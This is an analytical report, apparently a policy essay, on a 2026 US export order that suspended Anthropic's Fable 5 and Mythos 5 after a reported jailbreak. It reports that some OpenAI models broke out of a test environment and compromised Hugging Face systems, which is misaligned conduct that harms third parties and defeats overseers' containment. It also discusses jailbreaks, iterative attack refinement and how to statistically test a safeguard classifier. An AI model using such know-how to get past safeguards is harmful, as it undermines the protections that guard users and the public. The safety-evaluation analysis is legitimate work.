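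The government could also have disputed how much of Legion's loss the order caused. The ban covered the Canadian developers directly, but Legion's American staff lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic turned it off for everyone.

Judges tend to be cautious about second-guessing officials on national security, especially when the evidence is secret, but they don't always accept the government's evidence. In Anthropic's separate suit over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the record behind that decision as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge hearing a challenge to an export order might never weigh the record, because of ECRA's exemption.

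The other obstacle is that an order can end before a court rules on it. The June order lasted eighteen days, and courts normally stop hearing a dispute once the government has given the challenger what they wanted. Courts make exceptions for official acts that are likely to happen again but always end too soon for a ruling. Legion might have tried to use one, since Lutnick had kept the right to reassess, but a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for years of litigation.

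Anthropic had the strongest interest in a court ruling on the June order. It had sued over the Pentagon's designation, but this time it negotiated, and got Fable 5 back sooner than a court would probably have decided the case. Other developers are likely to negotiate for the same reason. In July, Ami Bera, a Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to show it a model before release. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order on AI, and that companies were now aware of this.

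## Carrying out a cut-off

Whether or not the June order was lawful, Anthropic had to carry it out on a Friday evening under threat of criminal penalties. It had to work out which models the order covered, stop new sessions and end the ones already running. Other companies' software was calling the models automatically, cloud resellers had to cut off their own customers, and some of Anthropic's staff could no longer use the models they worked on.

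### The evening of 12 June

There was also some doubt about which models the letter covered. One passage, quoted by Harvard Law Review, required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The passage that Bloomberg News quoted from its copy refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic seems to have read the letter narrowly, at least for some American partners. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly lost access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* concludes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept the model. If the EU agency lost the preview too, Anthropic was more cautious with foreign partners than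 the narrow reading required.

9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reproduces what Anthropic told users to expect. New chats would open on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, and existing chats with Fable 5 would end with an error. Programs that sent requests to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API (its interface for other software) would also get an error, and their owners would have to switch them to another Claude model.

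Anthropic could have passed the programs' requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, as it already did with requests its classifiers flagged. An error is more disruptive, but the program's owner finds out that something has changed. If requests had been switched automatically, a firm that had tested its software only on Fable 5 might have got worse answers for days without noticing.

Amazon had advertised Fable 5 for long-running jobs, and a job stopped in its seventh hour may lose all the work done so far. The government could let running jobs finish, but that would also let anyone already using the jailbreak finish.

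The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 pm, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. He got a greeting back just before 9:58 pm and, at 9:59, an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. The order was meant to take effect immediately, but his account lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Other accounts may have lost access earlier.

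IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a problem from 10:03 to 10:11 pm, minutes after Willison's script failed. Traffic displaced from Fable 5 may have overloaded Opus 4.8, but IsDown also lists errors on Opus 4.8 earlier that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

### Resellers and records

Anthropic couldn't cut off every customer by itself. AWS had announced two ways to get Fable 5 through Amazon. Anthropic operated one, Claude Platform on AWS, and could shut it down directly, but it needed Amazon's help with the other, Bedrock, which was Amazon's own service. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of Amazon's notice, shows that at 9:26 pm Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day throughout Copilot, its programming assistant,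 which had offered the model in ten places, from code editors to a phone app.

Revoking access may not deal with copies of the model that are already abroad. Channy (2026), on Amazon's news blog, listed Stockholm as one of the two regions where Bedrock offered Fable 5. If Amazon ran the model on servers there, a copy of the weights was already in Sweden when the order came, and it remained there after customers lost access. The letter also covered transfers within and between foreign countries, so Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to have the copy moved to another European data centre.

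A developer should record when each route closed, in case prosecutors later ask about the hours in between. It should also stop any automatic deletion of its logs. Anthropic kept Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so records from launch day would have started being deleted around 9 July. The 30-day limit didn't matter much in June because the order ended first, but in a longer dispute, the best evidence of whether anybody had misused the jailbreak could have been deleted before the dispute was resolved.

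### Why Americans lost access too

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter didn't order a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic would have had to separate American users from everyone else that evening, and it said it couldn't do that reliably.

The penalties also made a shutdown the safer choice, because each foreigner who got through could count as an unlicensed export, while wrongly blocking an American would only annoy a customer. If 50 million foreigners used a service and the developer's check caught 99% of them, half a million would still get through.

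A developer has four obvious kinds of evidence about a user's nationality:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the connection | Roughly which country the request comes from | Foreigners living in the US pass, Americans abroad don't, and a VPN can disguise the country |
| Billing address | Where the person or company paying is based | A visa holder in California has a Californian address, and free users may have given none |
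| Company registration | Whether the company itself is a foreign person | An American company can employ foreigners, in the US or abroad |
| Identity document | Citizenship, if the document is a passport | Visa holders can have US driving licences, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its owner has a green card |

Identity documents are the best of the four, but they take time to collect. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a check usually takes under five minutes and may require a live selfie. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) puts the company's monthly users in the tens of millions. Either number is too many to check in an evening. A document check also identifies only the person who opened the account, and many requests come from software that serves a whole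 office.

The cut-off should have been easier for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations had it. But an American bank with access might still have had engineers on work visas. The letter of 26 June offered a sensible solution, which according to Axios was to let the approved organisations' foreign employees use the model too, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality.

### The new terms on identity documents

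TechCrunch reported on 22 June, while both models were still off, that Anthropic's new privacy policy allowed it to ask users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a digital template of their face. Many readers could have assumed that Anthropic was preparing to limit access to Americans.

The dates count against this. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, the day before the models came out and four days before the order. Anthropic did update a separate policy on identity checks on 17 June, five days after the order. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the update was for people appealing against a flag on their account and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

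Anthropic is the only source for the purpose of the 17 June update. The Miami Herald points out that the company's wording covers more than an appeals process. Anthropic's help page says users may have to identify themselves "when accessing certain capabilities", and lists compliance with legal obligations as one reason for the checks. TechCrunch suggested that the change might partly be a response to pressure from the administration.

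There is no sign that Anthropic used the checks to enforce the order. The new privacy terms took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 had returned to users worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, they cover only consumer accounts, not business plans or the developer platform. Anthropic could use such checks to help carry out a future order, but it would need another method for its business customers.

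### Foreign staff and the repair

Employers know more about their staff than about their customers. American employers have to check that each new employee may legally work in the country, so Anthropic could probably tell which of its staff the order covered. Outsiders found this harder to tell, and rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy couldn't use his employer's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* repeated the claim in its headline, but the article explained that he has a green card and was exempt.

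An order that also cuts off staff could hinder the repair it was meant to bring about. To confirm a jailbreak, an engineer has to try it on the model, then try it again with variations after each attempted fix. Engineers can write rules and examples for a separate classifier without the model, but they need it for probes that read its internal activations and for any realistic test of the finished safeguards.

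Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. If some of them were on visas, they lost access to the model when the company needed them for the repair. Anthropic doesn't mention any delay from this in its account of the repair, so the effect may have been small.

The first relaxation of the order was also oddly designed for this purpose. From 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Read literally, the order let a German engineer on a work visa use the version with fewer safeguards but not test the safeguards on the other one.

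### Customers who had built on the model

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and GitHub's business customers had to opt in to use it, so few firms can have depended on it completely. Legion LegalTech, which sued, was evidently an exception. The same order against a model that had been out for a year would do much more damage.

A week after the order, Info-Tech Research Group noted that both models were still offline with no confirmed return date. Customers couldn't tell whether to wait a few days or start rebuilding their software around another model.

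Lawyers' first advice was to find out where a company was using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends checking sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might call them, as well as direct logins. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Old model names and fallback rules might also still point to it.

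A company whose internal tool gives foreign employees access to a controlled model may be making deemed exports of its own, according to Greenberg Traurig. The law firm therefore advises companies to identify which foreign staff could access the models, check whether any supplier still routes requests to those models, and record when access stopped and which model replaced it.

Another law firm, Steptoe, recommends not letting anything critical depend on a single tool or model. Opus 4.8 was a convenient backup in June because it was immediately available and came from the same supplier, but it would have been useless if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. A second supplier protects against that, though Greenberg Traurig warns that switching may conflict with promises to customers, data-handling rules or industry regulations. A company needs to settle these questions and test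 the backup beforehand, and to plan for other companies switching to the same model at the same time.

Greenberg Traurig also recommends reviewing contracts with suppliers. A contract cannot override a government order, but it can settle who pays for the interruption, whether the customer gets a refund and how soon the customer can leave. A company should also be careful about promising its own clients a particular model.

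### A checklist for drafting an order

The government could avoid some of this disruption by specifying in the order what evidence of nationality is good enough. For example, it could tell the developer to block foreign connections within a few hours and collect signed declarations from the remaining users within a week. A developer that followed these steps would face no penalty if a user lied. Some foreigners would get through, and if officials thought that too dangerous, they should openly order a full shutdown and justify the disruption to Americans.

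The table compares what a workable order would include with what the June letter is known to have contained.

| Item | What the order should specify | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Exact versions, including previews, and what to do with copies abroad | Named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but also used the looser phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" |
| Covered persons | Who counts, and what evidence the developer may rely on | Used the legal term "foreign person"; no known standard for checking |
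| Repair and testing | An exemption for the developer's staff, government testers and the researchers who reported the flaw | Covered Anthropic's own foreign staff; no known exemption |
| Time to comply | A few hours to stop new sessions, and longer for resellers and running jobs | Immediate effect |
| Resellers | Which companies must act, and who has to notify them | No known instructions; Anthropic contacted Amazon itself |
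| Evidence | The technique and the test results, in confidence if necessary | No details of the security concern |
| Ending the order | An end date or a test to pass, and the official who decides | In force until BIS sent another letter; no known criteria |

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June raised several of these gaps. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would end the licence requirement, and who in the administration would decide.

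The letter of 26 June had a similar weakness, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". A company that got Mythos 5 back couldn't count on keeping it. An order is also harder to end when the developer hasn't seen the evidence behind it, because the developer can't tell which repair would satisfy the government.

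## Deciding when access can be restored

The June order had no end date, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would end it. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. Lutnick hadn't explained those concerns in his letter, so nobody could test whether Anthropic had addressed them.

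### The partial release of Mythos 5

The government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 first. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model (quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). He was more likely referring to the government's knowledge of who the users would be than to the cyber classifiers, because Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 with those switched off. The letter listed the users in an annex, and Anthropic described them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

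This step therefore had little to do with repairing the jailbreak of Fable 5. The government could have approved a list of users on 13 June, which would have reduced many defenders' loss of access from two weeks to a day.

Access widened slowly even after the controls ended. On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and said the model would soon reach partners' own defence tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

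### The government's account and Anthropic's

When Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, he briefly explained the decision in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither passage mentions a classifier or a test result.

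In a letter to Anthropic that reporters saw, Lutnick listed three things the company had agreed to do, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic alone.

| Subject | Lutnick's post and letter, as reported | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The repair | Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks | A new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
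| Government tests | An evaluation of diversion risks, with no results | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that both are extraordinarily strong |
| Future models | Anthropic will cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models | Officials get earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them |
| Sharing information | Anthropic will report malicious activity | Anthropic will also report significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publication |
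| Joint research | Not among the three reported commitments | Dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for government work |

Anthropic also promised to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The promise to report jailbreaks is the most relevant to the June dispute, because officials learned of the jailbreak at issue from Amazon. Early access is also useful, but it isn't new. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as part of red-teaming that took thousands of hours in total. Amazon's researchers still found a way past the safeguards within days.

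The research teams and computing power may improve future safeguards, but they did not make Fable 5 any safer on 1 July. Anthropic had other reasons to offer them. As Bove points out, open hostility with the administration could interfere with the company's share listing. When a developer has to negotiate to get an order lifted, the government can ask for concessions that have little to do with the original danger.

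### The 99% claim

Anthropic's figure applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". For the remaining cases, the company says the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much the code varied between them.

Some coverage overstated the result. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%, whereas Anthropic wrote only "over 99%". Of 1,000 requests of the same kind, about one would get through at 99.9%, but up to ten could at 99%.

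The number of attempts matters because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a tester tries the technique n times and the classifier blocks every attempt. If each attempt really has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent attempts, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
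|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a jailbreak technique is tried 300 times and blocked every time, one can be 95% confident that it works at most about 1% of the time. If it worked more often than that, 300 blocks in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that it works at most 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 attempts, all blocked.

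Each successful jailbreak increases the number of attempts the test needs. If 3 of 300 attempts succeeded, the observed blocking rate would be 99%, but the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.6%. With three successes, a tester would need 773 attempts to bring the bound down to 1%. Anthropic's remark about the remaining cases suggests that its classifier missed a few, so 300 attempts probably wouldn't have been enough to support its claim at this level of confidence.

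The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the tester uses ten codebases and tries each one 30 times. If the classifier's decision depends entirely on the codebase, 29 of the 30 attempts on each add no information. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

### Altered versions and new techniques

Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to requests like those it tested. An attacker whose request fails can change the wording, split the task into other steps or present the code differently, and the calculation above sets no upper limit on how often the new version will work.

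Government testers have shown that this kind of revision can succeed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system they built to keep improving an attack. It turned one of the less effective jailbreaks into an effective universal one. The attack targeted earlier safeguards, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with Fable 5.

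The ability also remains in the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* argues that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing against techniques not yet found.

Anthropic's new classifiers seem to react to more than Amazon's exact wording. Anthropic wrote on X that they would block "more cybersecurity tasks", and they also catch ordinary debugging. They may well stop some variations on that wording, but Anthropic's 99% figure doesn't show how many.

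If a tester drew 300 variations at random from a large pool and the classifier blocked them all, the 1% bound would apply to the pool. It would still be a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed, because a skilled attacker doesn't choose at random. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, an expert's choices worked far more often than random ones. For new techniques, the number of hours experts need to find one is a more useful measure.

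### The cost to programmers

Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't estimate how many more. The best available measurement is from Mercor, which ran its own benchmarks on the model before and after the cut-off. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports the share of tasks that each version solved on the first try:

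| Test | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from records of a running system | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Debugging accounts for nearly all the loss, which makes sense because looking for the cause of a fault resembles looking for a vulnerability. Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the software tests overall, about 10 points lower than before but still ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. The small change in professional services was within the margin of error.

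A rough estimate from these scores is that the new classifier diverted about half of the software tasks to Opus 4.8. This assumes that the whole drop came from diverted tasks and that Opus did as well on them as on the rest. The real share could be quite different, since Opus may have handled only part of a task, or the diverted tasks may have been unusually hard. Mercor's results also don't show how many of the blocks were mistakes, though its benchmark is meant to represent normal software work.

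The 99% figure therefore measures only how often the classifier blocks the reported technique, not how much legitimate programming work it also diverts. A classifier that sent every programming request to Opus 4.8 would block the technique 100% of the time, but it would make Fable 5 useless to programmers.

### CAISI's view of the earlier safeguards

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had apparently led to the order.

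CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic. On 9 June, three days before the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and another official on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible.

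Outsiders therefore can't see what CAISI tested, when it ran the tests or what its researchers wrote. An unnamed official told Axios that CAISI found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, and that may also be true, since strong safeguards can still fail against one particular request.

CAISI's reported praise weakens one possible reason for the order, that Fable 5's safeguards were poor in general, but it doesn't prove that the order was unjustified. A person close to Anthropic also said that the government had tested the model before release and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

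The government has offered several other grounds. Lutnick's first letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to act, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler cited an evaluation of the risks, which he assigned to CAISI. CAISI reportedly admired the safeguards.

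Each of these grounds requires a different condition for ending the order. If the danger was the jailbreak, a tested repair should have been enough. If it was diversion, the government needed better checks on users, which a classifier for code-repair requests doesn't provide. If the problem was Anthropic's attitude, promises of cooperation were relevant, but the company could have made them in a day. The government withdrew the controls after receiving a repair and promises, but explained its decision by referring to diversion. Another developer could learn very little from this about how to restore access to its own model.

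### What a usable end condition would contain

On 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions on AI models. They wanted it to distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, vulnerabilities that a developer can repair, and capabilities that create an unacceptable risk. The distinction is useful because better safeguards can end an order in the first two cases but may not in the third.

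For a jailbreak like Amazon's, the order could specify the test the developer has to pass. For example, a tester might run the reported technique once on each of 1,000 different pieces of code and allow at most three successes, which would put the upper bound on the success rate below 1%. Experts could then spend a fixed number of hours trying altered versions of the technique. The developer would pass this part if the experts got nothing that attackers couldn't already get from other tools. The tester should keep the altered versions secret beforehand, or the developer could train its classifier on them.

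The order should also limit how many harmless requests the repaired model may block. Without a limit, the easiest way to pass is to block nearly everything that resembles the technique. A tester could check the block rate with a few hundred ordinary debugging tasks, much as Mercor did.

CAISI has the expertise to run such a test, but it is part of the department that issued the order. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. A second tester, chosen by neither the department nor the developer, would make the result more credible. Both testers could publish the number of attempts and successes without revealing the technique.

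The official in charge should have a deadline. A script can run 1,000 attempts in a day or so and experts might need another week, so ten working days from the developer's request seems reasonable. The order also has to specify what happens if the official does nothing. If the restrictions continue, the government faces no consequence for missing the deadline. It would be better for the order to lapse unless the official gives written reasons for a short extension.

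The developer also needs a way to appeal to someone other than the official who signed the order, especially under export law, where the usual route to judicial review is unavailable. Whoever hears the appeal would need security clearance, since the government may have evidence it can't show the company. The senators asked for similar protections, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and reconsideration or appeal.

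A fixed test would still let officials respond to new attacks. If they learned of one the day after the developer passed, they could issue a new order with its own evidence and test. Lutnick instead kept the right to bring back the controls, but he set no criteria for using it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes. The exact terms of the commitments are also undisclosed, so Anthropic's customers can't judge how likely they are to lose the model again.

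## Whether comparable models are treated alike

Anthropic warned on 12 June that applying the standard behind the order to the whole industry would halt every developer's releases. The government didn't do that. Within four weeks OpenAI and SpaceXAI were offering new flagship models to the public, while Mythos 5 was still limited to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

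Equal treatment here means models with similar capabilities and similarly weak safeguards face similar measures. Both conditions matter because an order may be unnecessary for a model that can barely write an exploit, even if anyone can jailbreak it, or for a very capable model that almost nobody can jailbreak. The measures don't have to be identical. Delaying a launch keeps a model from the public much as withdrawing a released model does, but it doesn't break software that customers have already built on the model.

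| Model | Cyber capability | Known weakness | Known government limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Amazon's jailbreak, which Anthropic calls narrow; FAR.AI found no universal one in July | Licence required for every foreign person, 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.5 | Found the same flaws as in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic | AISI found a universal jailbreak; FAR.AI found none | None known |
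| GPT-5.6 Sol | Close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark, according to OpenAI | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak | About 20 organisations at first, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | The first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber | No comparable outside test known | None known; OpenAI staged the release |
| Grok 4.5 | No known comparison with Mythos | Universal jailbreaks at an average cost of $58 | None known |
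| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No known comparison with Mythos | Universal jailbreaks at an average cost of $278 | None known |
| Kimi K2.7 | Found the same flaws as in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic | Open weights, so users can remove the safeguards | None known |

GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison for the June order because it was already on sale. Its known jailbreak was broader than Fable 5's, and if Anthropic's tests are right, GPT-5.5 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report anyway. The case for treating the two models differently therefore depends on what else each could do without safeguards. Fable 5 was probably much more capable without them, but Amazon's jailbreak may not have unlocked its additional abilities.

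Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raise the opposite problem, since they may be less capable but are much easier to jailbreak. If the number of people who jailbreak a model falls in proportion to the cost of doing so, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* implies that at least fifty times as many people would succeed with Gemini as with Fable 5. Each misuse of Fable 5 would then have to do at least fifty times the damage for the two models to be equally dangerous. This estimate is very rough, because FAR.AI looked only for universal jailbreaks and tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had repaired it. Officials couldn't have used the results in June, because FAR.AI published them on 29 July, but they could have used them since.

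### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

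Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. A White House official later described this as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it only stops officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence. Another section leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so the Commerce Department could require a licence for Fable 5 under export law without contradicting the order's wording, though doing so did contradict the general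 message.

The framework does little to ensure equal treatment. It covers models based on their cyber capability, not their safeguards, so a model like Grok 4.5 could be left out if it scored just below the threshold, however easy it was to jailbreak. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently, because the process is classified. A developer that thinks a rival got better treatment can't sue under the order, which creates no enforceable rights.

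### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, before the 60 days had run out and before the framework existed. At the government's request, OpenAI gave access to only about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reports that customers needed government clearance, but describes the process as OpenAI sharing names and officials giving feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have thought the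 officials had a real say. He did not object to extensive safety testing, but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

According to published accounts, the request was prompted by general worries about Sol's capabilities, not by a jailbreak. OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and stayed below the Critical level on OpenAI's risk scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but didn't produce a complete working one by itself.

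In practice, OpenAI's treatment was closer to Anthropic's than the legal difference suggests. On the day Sol went to about 20 organisations, Lutnick allowed more than 100 to use Mythos 5. Both groups were trusted partners in the United States whose names the government knew. But OpenAI had agreed to its limits before launch, had no existing Sol customers to cut off, and faced no reported threat of criminal penalties. Anthropic was restricted after launch and had to cut off customers under such a threat. Its foreign employees also needed a licence to work with its own models.

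The preview ended on Thursday 9 July, thirteen days after it began. CAISI had tested Sol, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop*. Altman told CNBC that officials had raised concerns and that "we made many changes through the process", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 After US Scrutiny*. The report has no details of the changes, so another developer couldn't copy them.

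### Permission that nobody required

Axios's source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". According to NDTV, the White House denied giving permission because it is wary of seeming to favour regulation. On his first day in office, Trump had cancelled a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government.

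The two statements are compatible. The executive order didn't require OpenAI to get permission, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market and had good reason to wait for approval. It is less clear what officials would have done if OpenAI had launched without it. Kessler's warning in July that BIS had "tools" for restricting models whose developers skip the voluntary process suggests they would at least have considered an order. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the framework as backed by the threat of export controls.

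Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly said the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear such a system, without published criteria or an appeal process, lets the government discriminate between companies. Discrimination is also hard to prove under such a system. If officials hold back one model for thirteen days and another for eighteen, outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflects the models, the companies or how quickly the engineers worked.

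### Astra and the GAO's findings

The release of GPT-6 Astra is difficult to reconcile with the idea that more capable models face stricter government limits. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Astra was also the first model to reach Critical on OpenAI's own scale, a level that Sol hadn't reached. But when Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days, according to the Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (Standart).

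OpenAI had delayed Astra to strengthen its security and made the public version refuse advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working proof of concept for a software flaw. Approved security professionals were to get a less restricted version later. Officials may have tested Astra in private and found these limits sufficient, which would make the lighter treatment reasonable. If someone jailbroke Astra into writing a proof of concept, the official response would be a better test of equal treatment, since exploit code was apparently the most serious part of Amazon's report on Fable 5.

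OpenAI's models had also been involved in a real attack by then. In July, some of them broke out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August, Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that the GPT-5.6 models had become available for government work only weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous attack. The incident is better evidence about OpenAI's containment than about whether the public could jailbreak Sol, even though it at first looks much worse than a report of a few minor software flaws. The attack came out of OpenAI's own testing, and Standart reports that an internal research model, never meant for release, played the main part.

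The GAO's covert tests give little basis for singling out one company, since investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms and the results couldn't support a ranking. By the time the GAO published the results on 18 November, all four companies had newer models or safeguards, so withdrawing the tested versions would have achieved little. The GAO, which works for Congress, also can't send export-control letters.

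Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, gave the clearest response. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and said one of its first hearings would examine the risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Homeland Security Newswire adds that she raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. Such a requirement could treat companies more equally than the June letter did if it covered every model above a published threshold.

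The administration had meanwhile set up new bodies with broader remits. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its job includes recommending enforcement priorities and coordinating cases involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Coordination could make prosecutions more consistent, but it doesn't establish which jailbreaks would lead to a developer losing access to the market.

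Developers have no threshold for models equivalent to the one in BIS's November rule on chips. That threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. An exporter can calculate whether its own sale exceeds that number and whether a competitor's does.

### Whether the risks were really different

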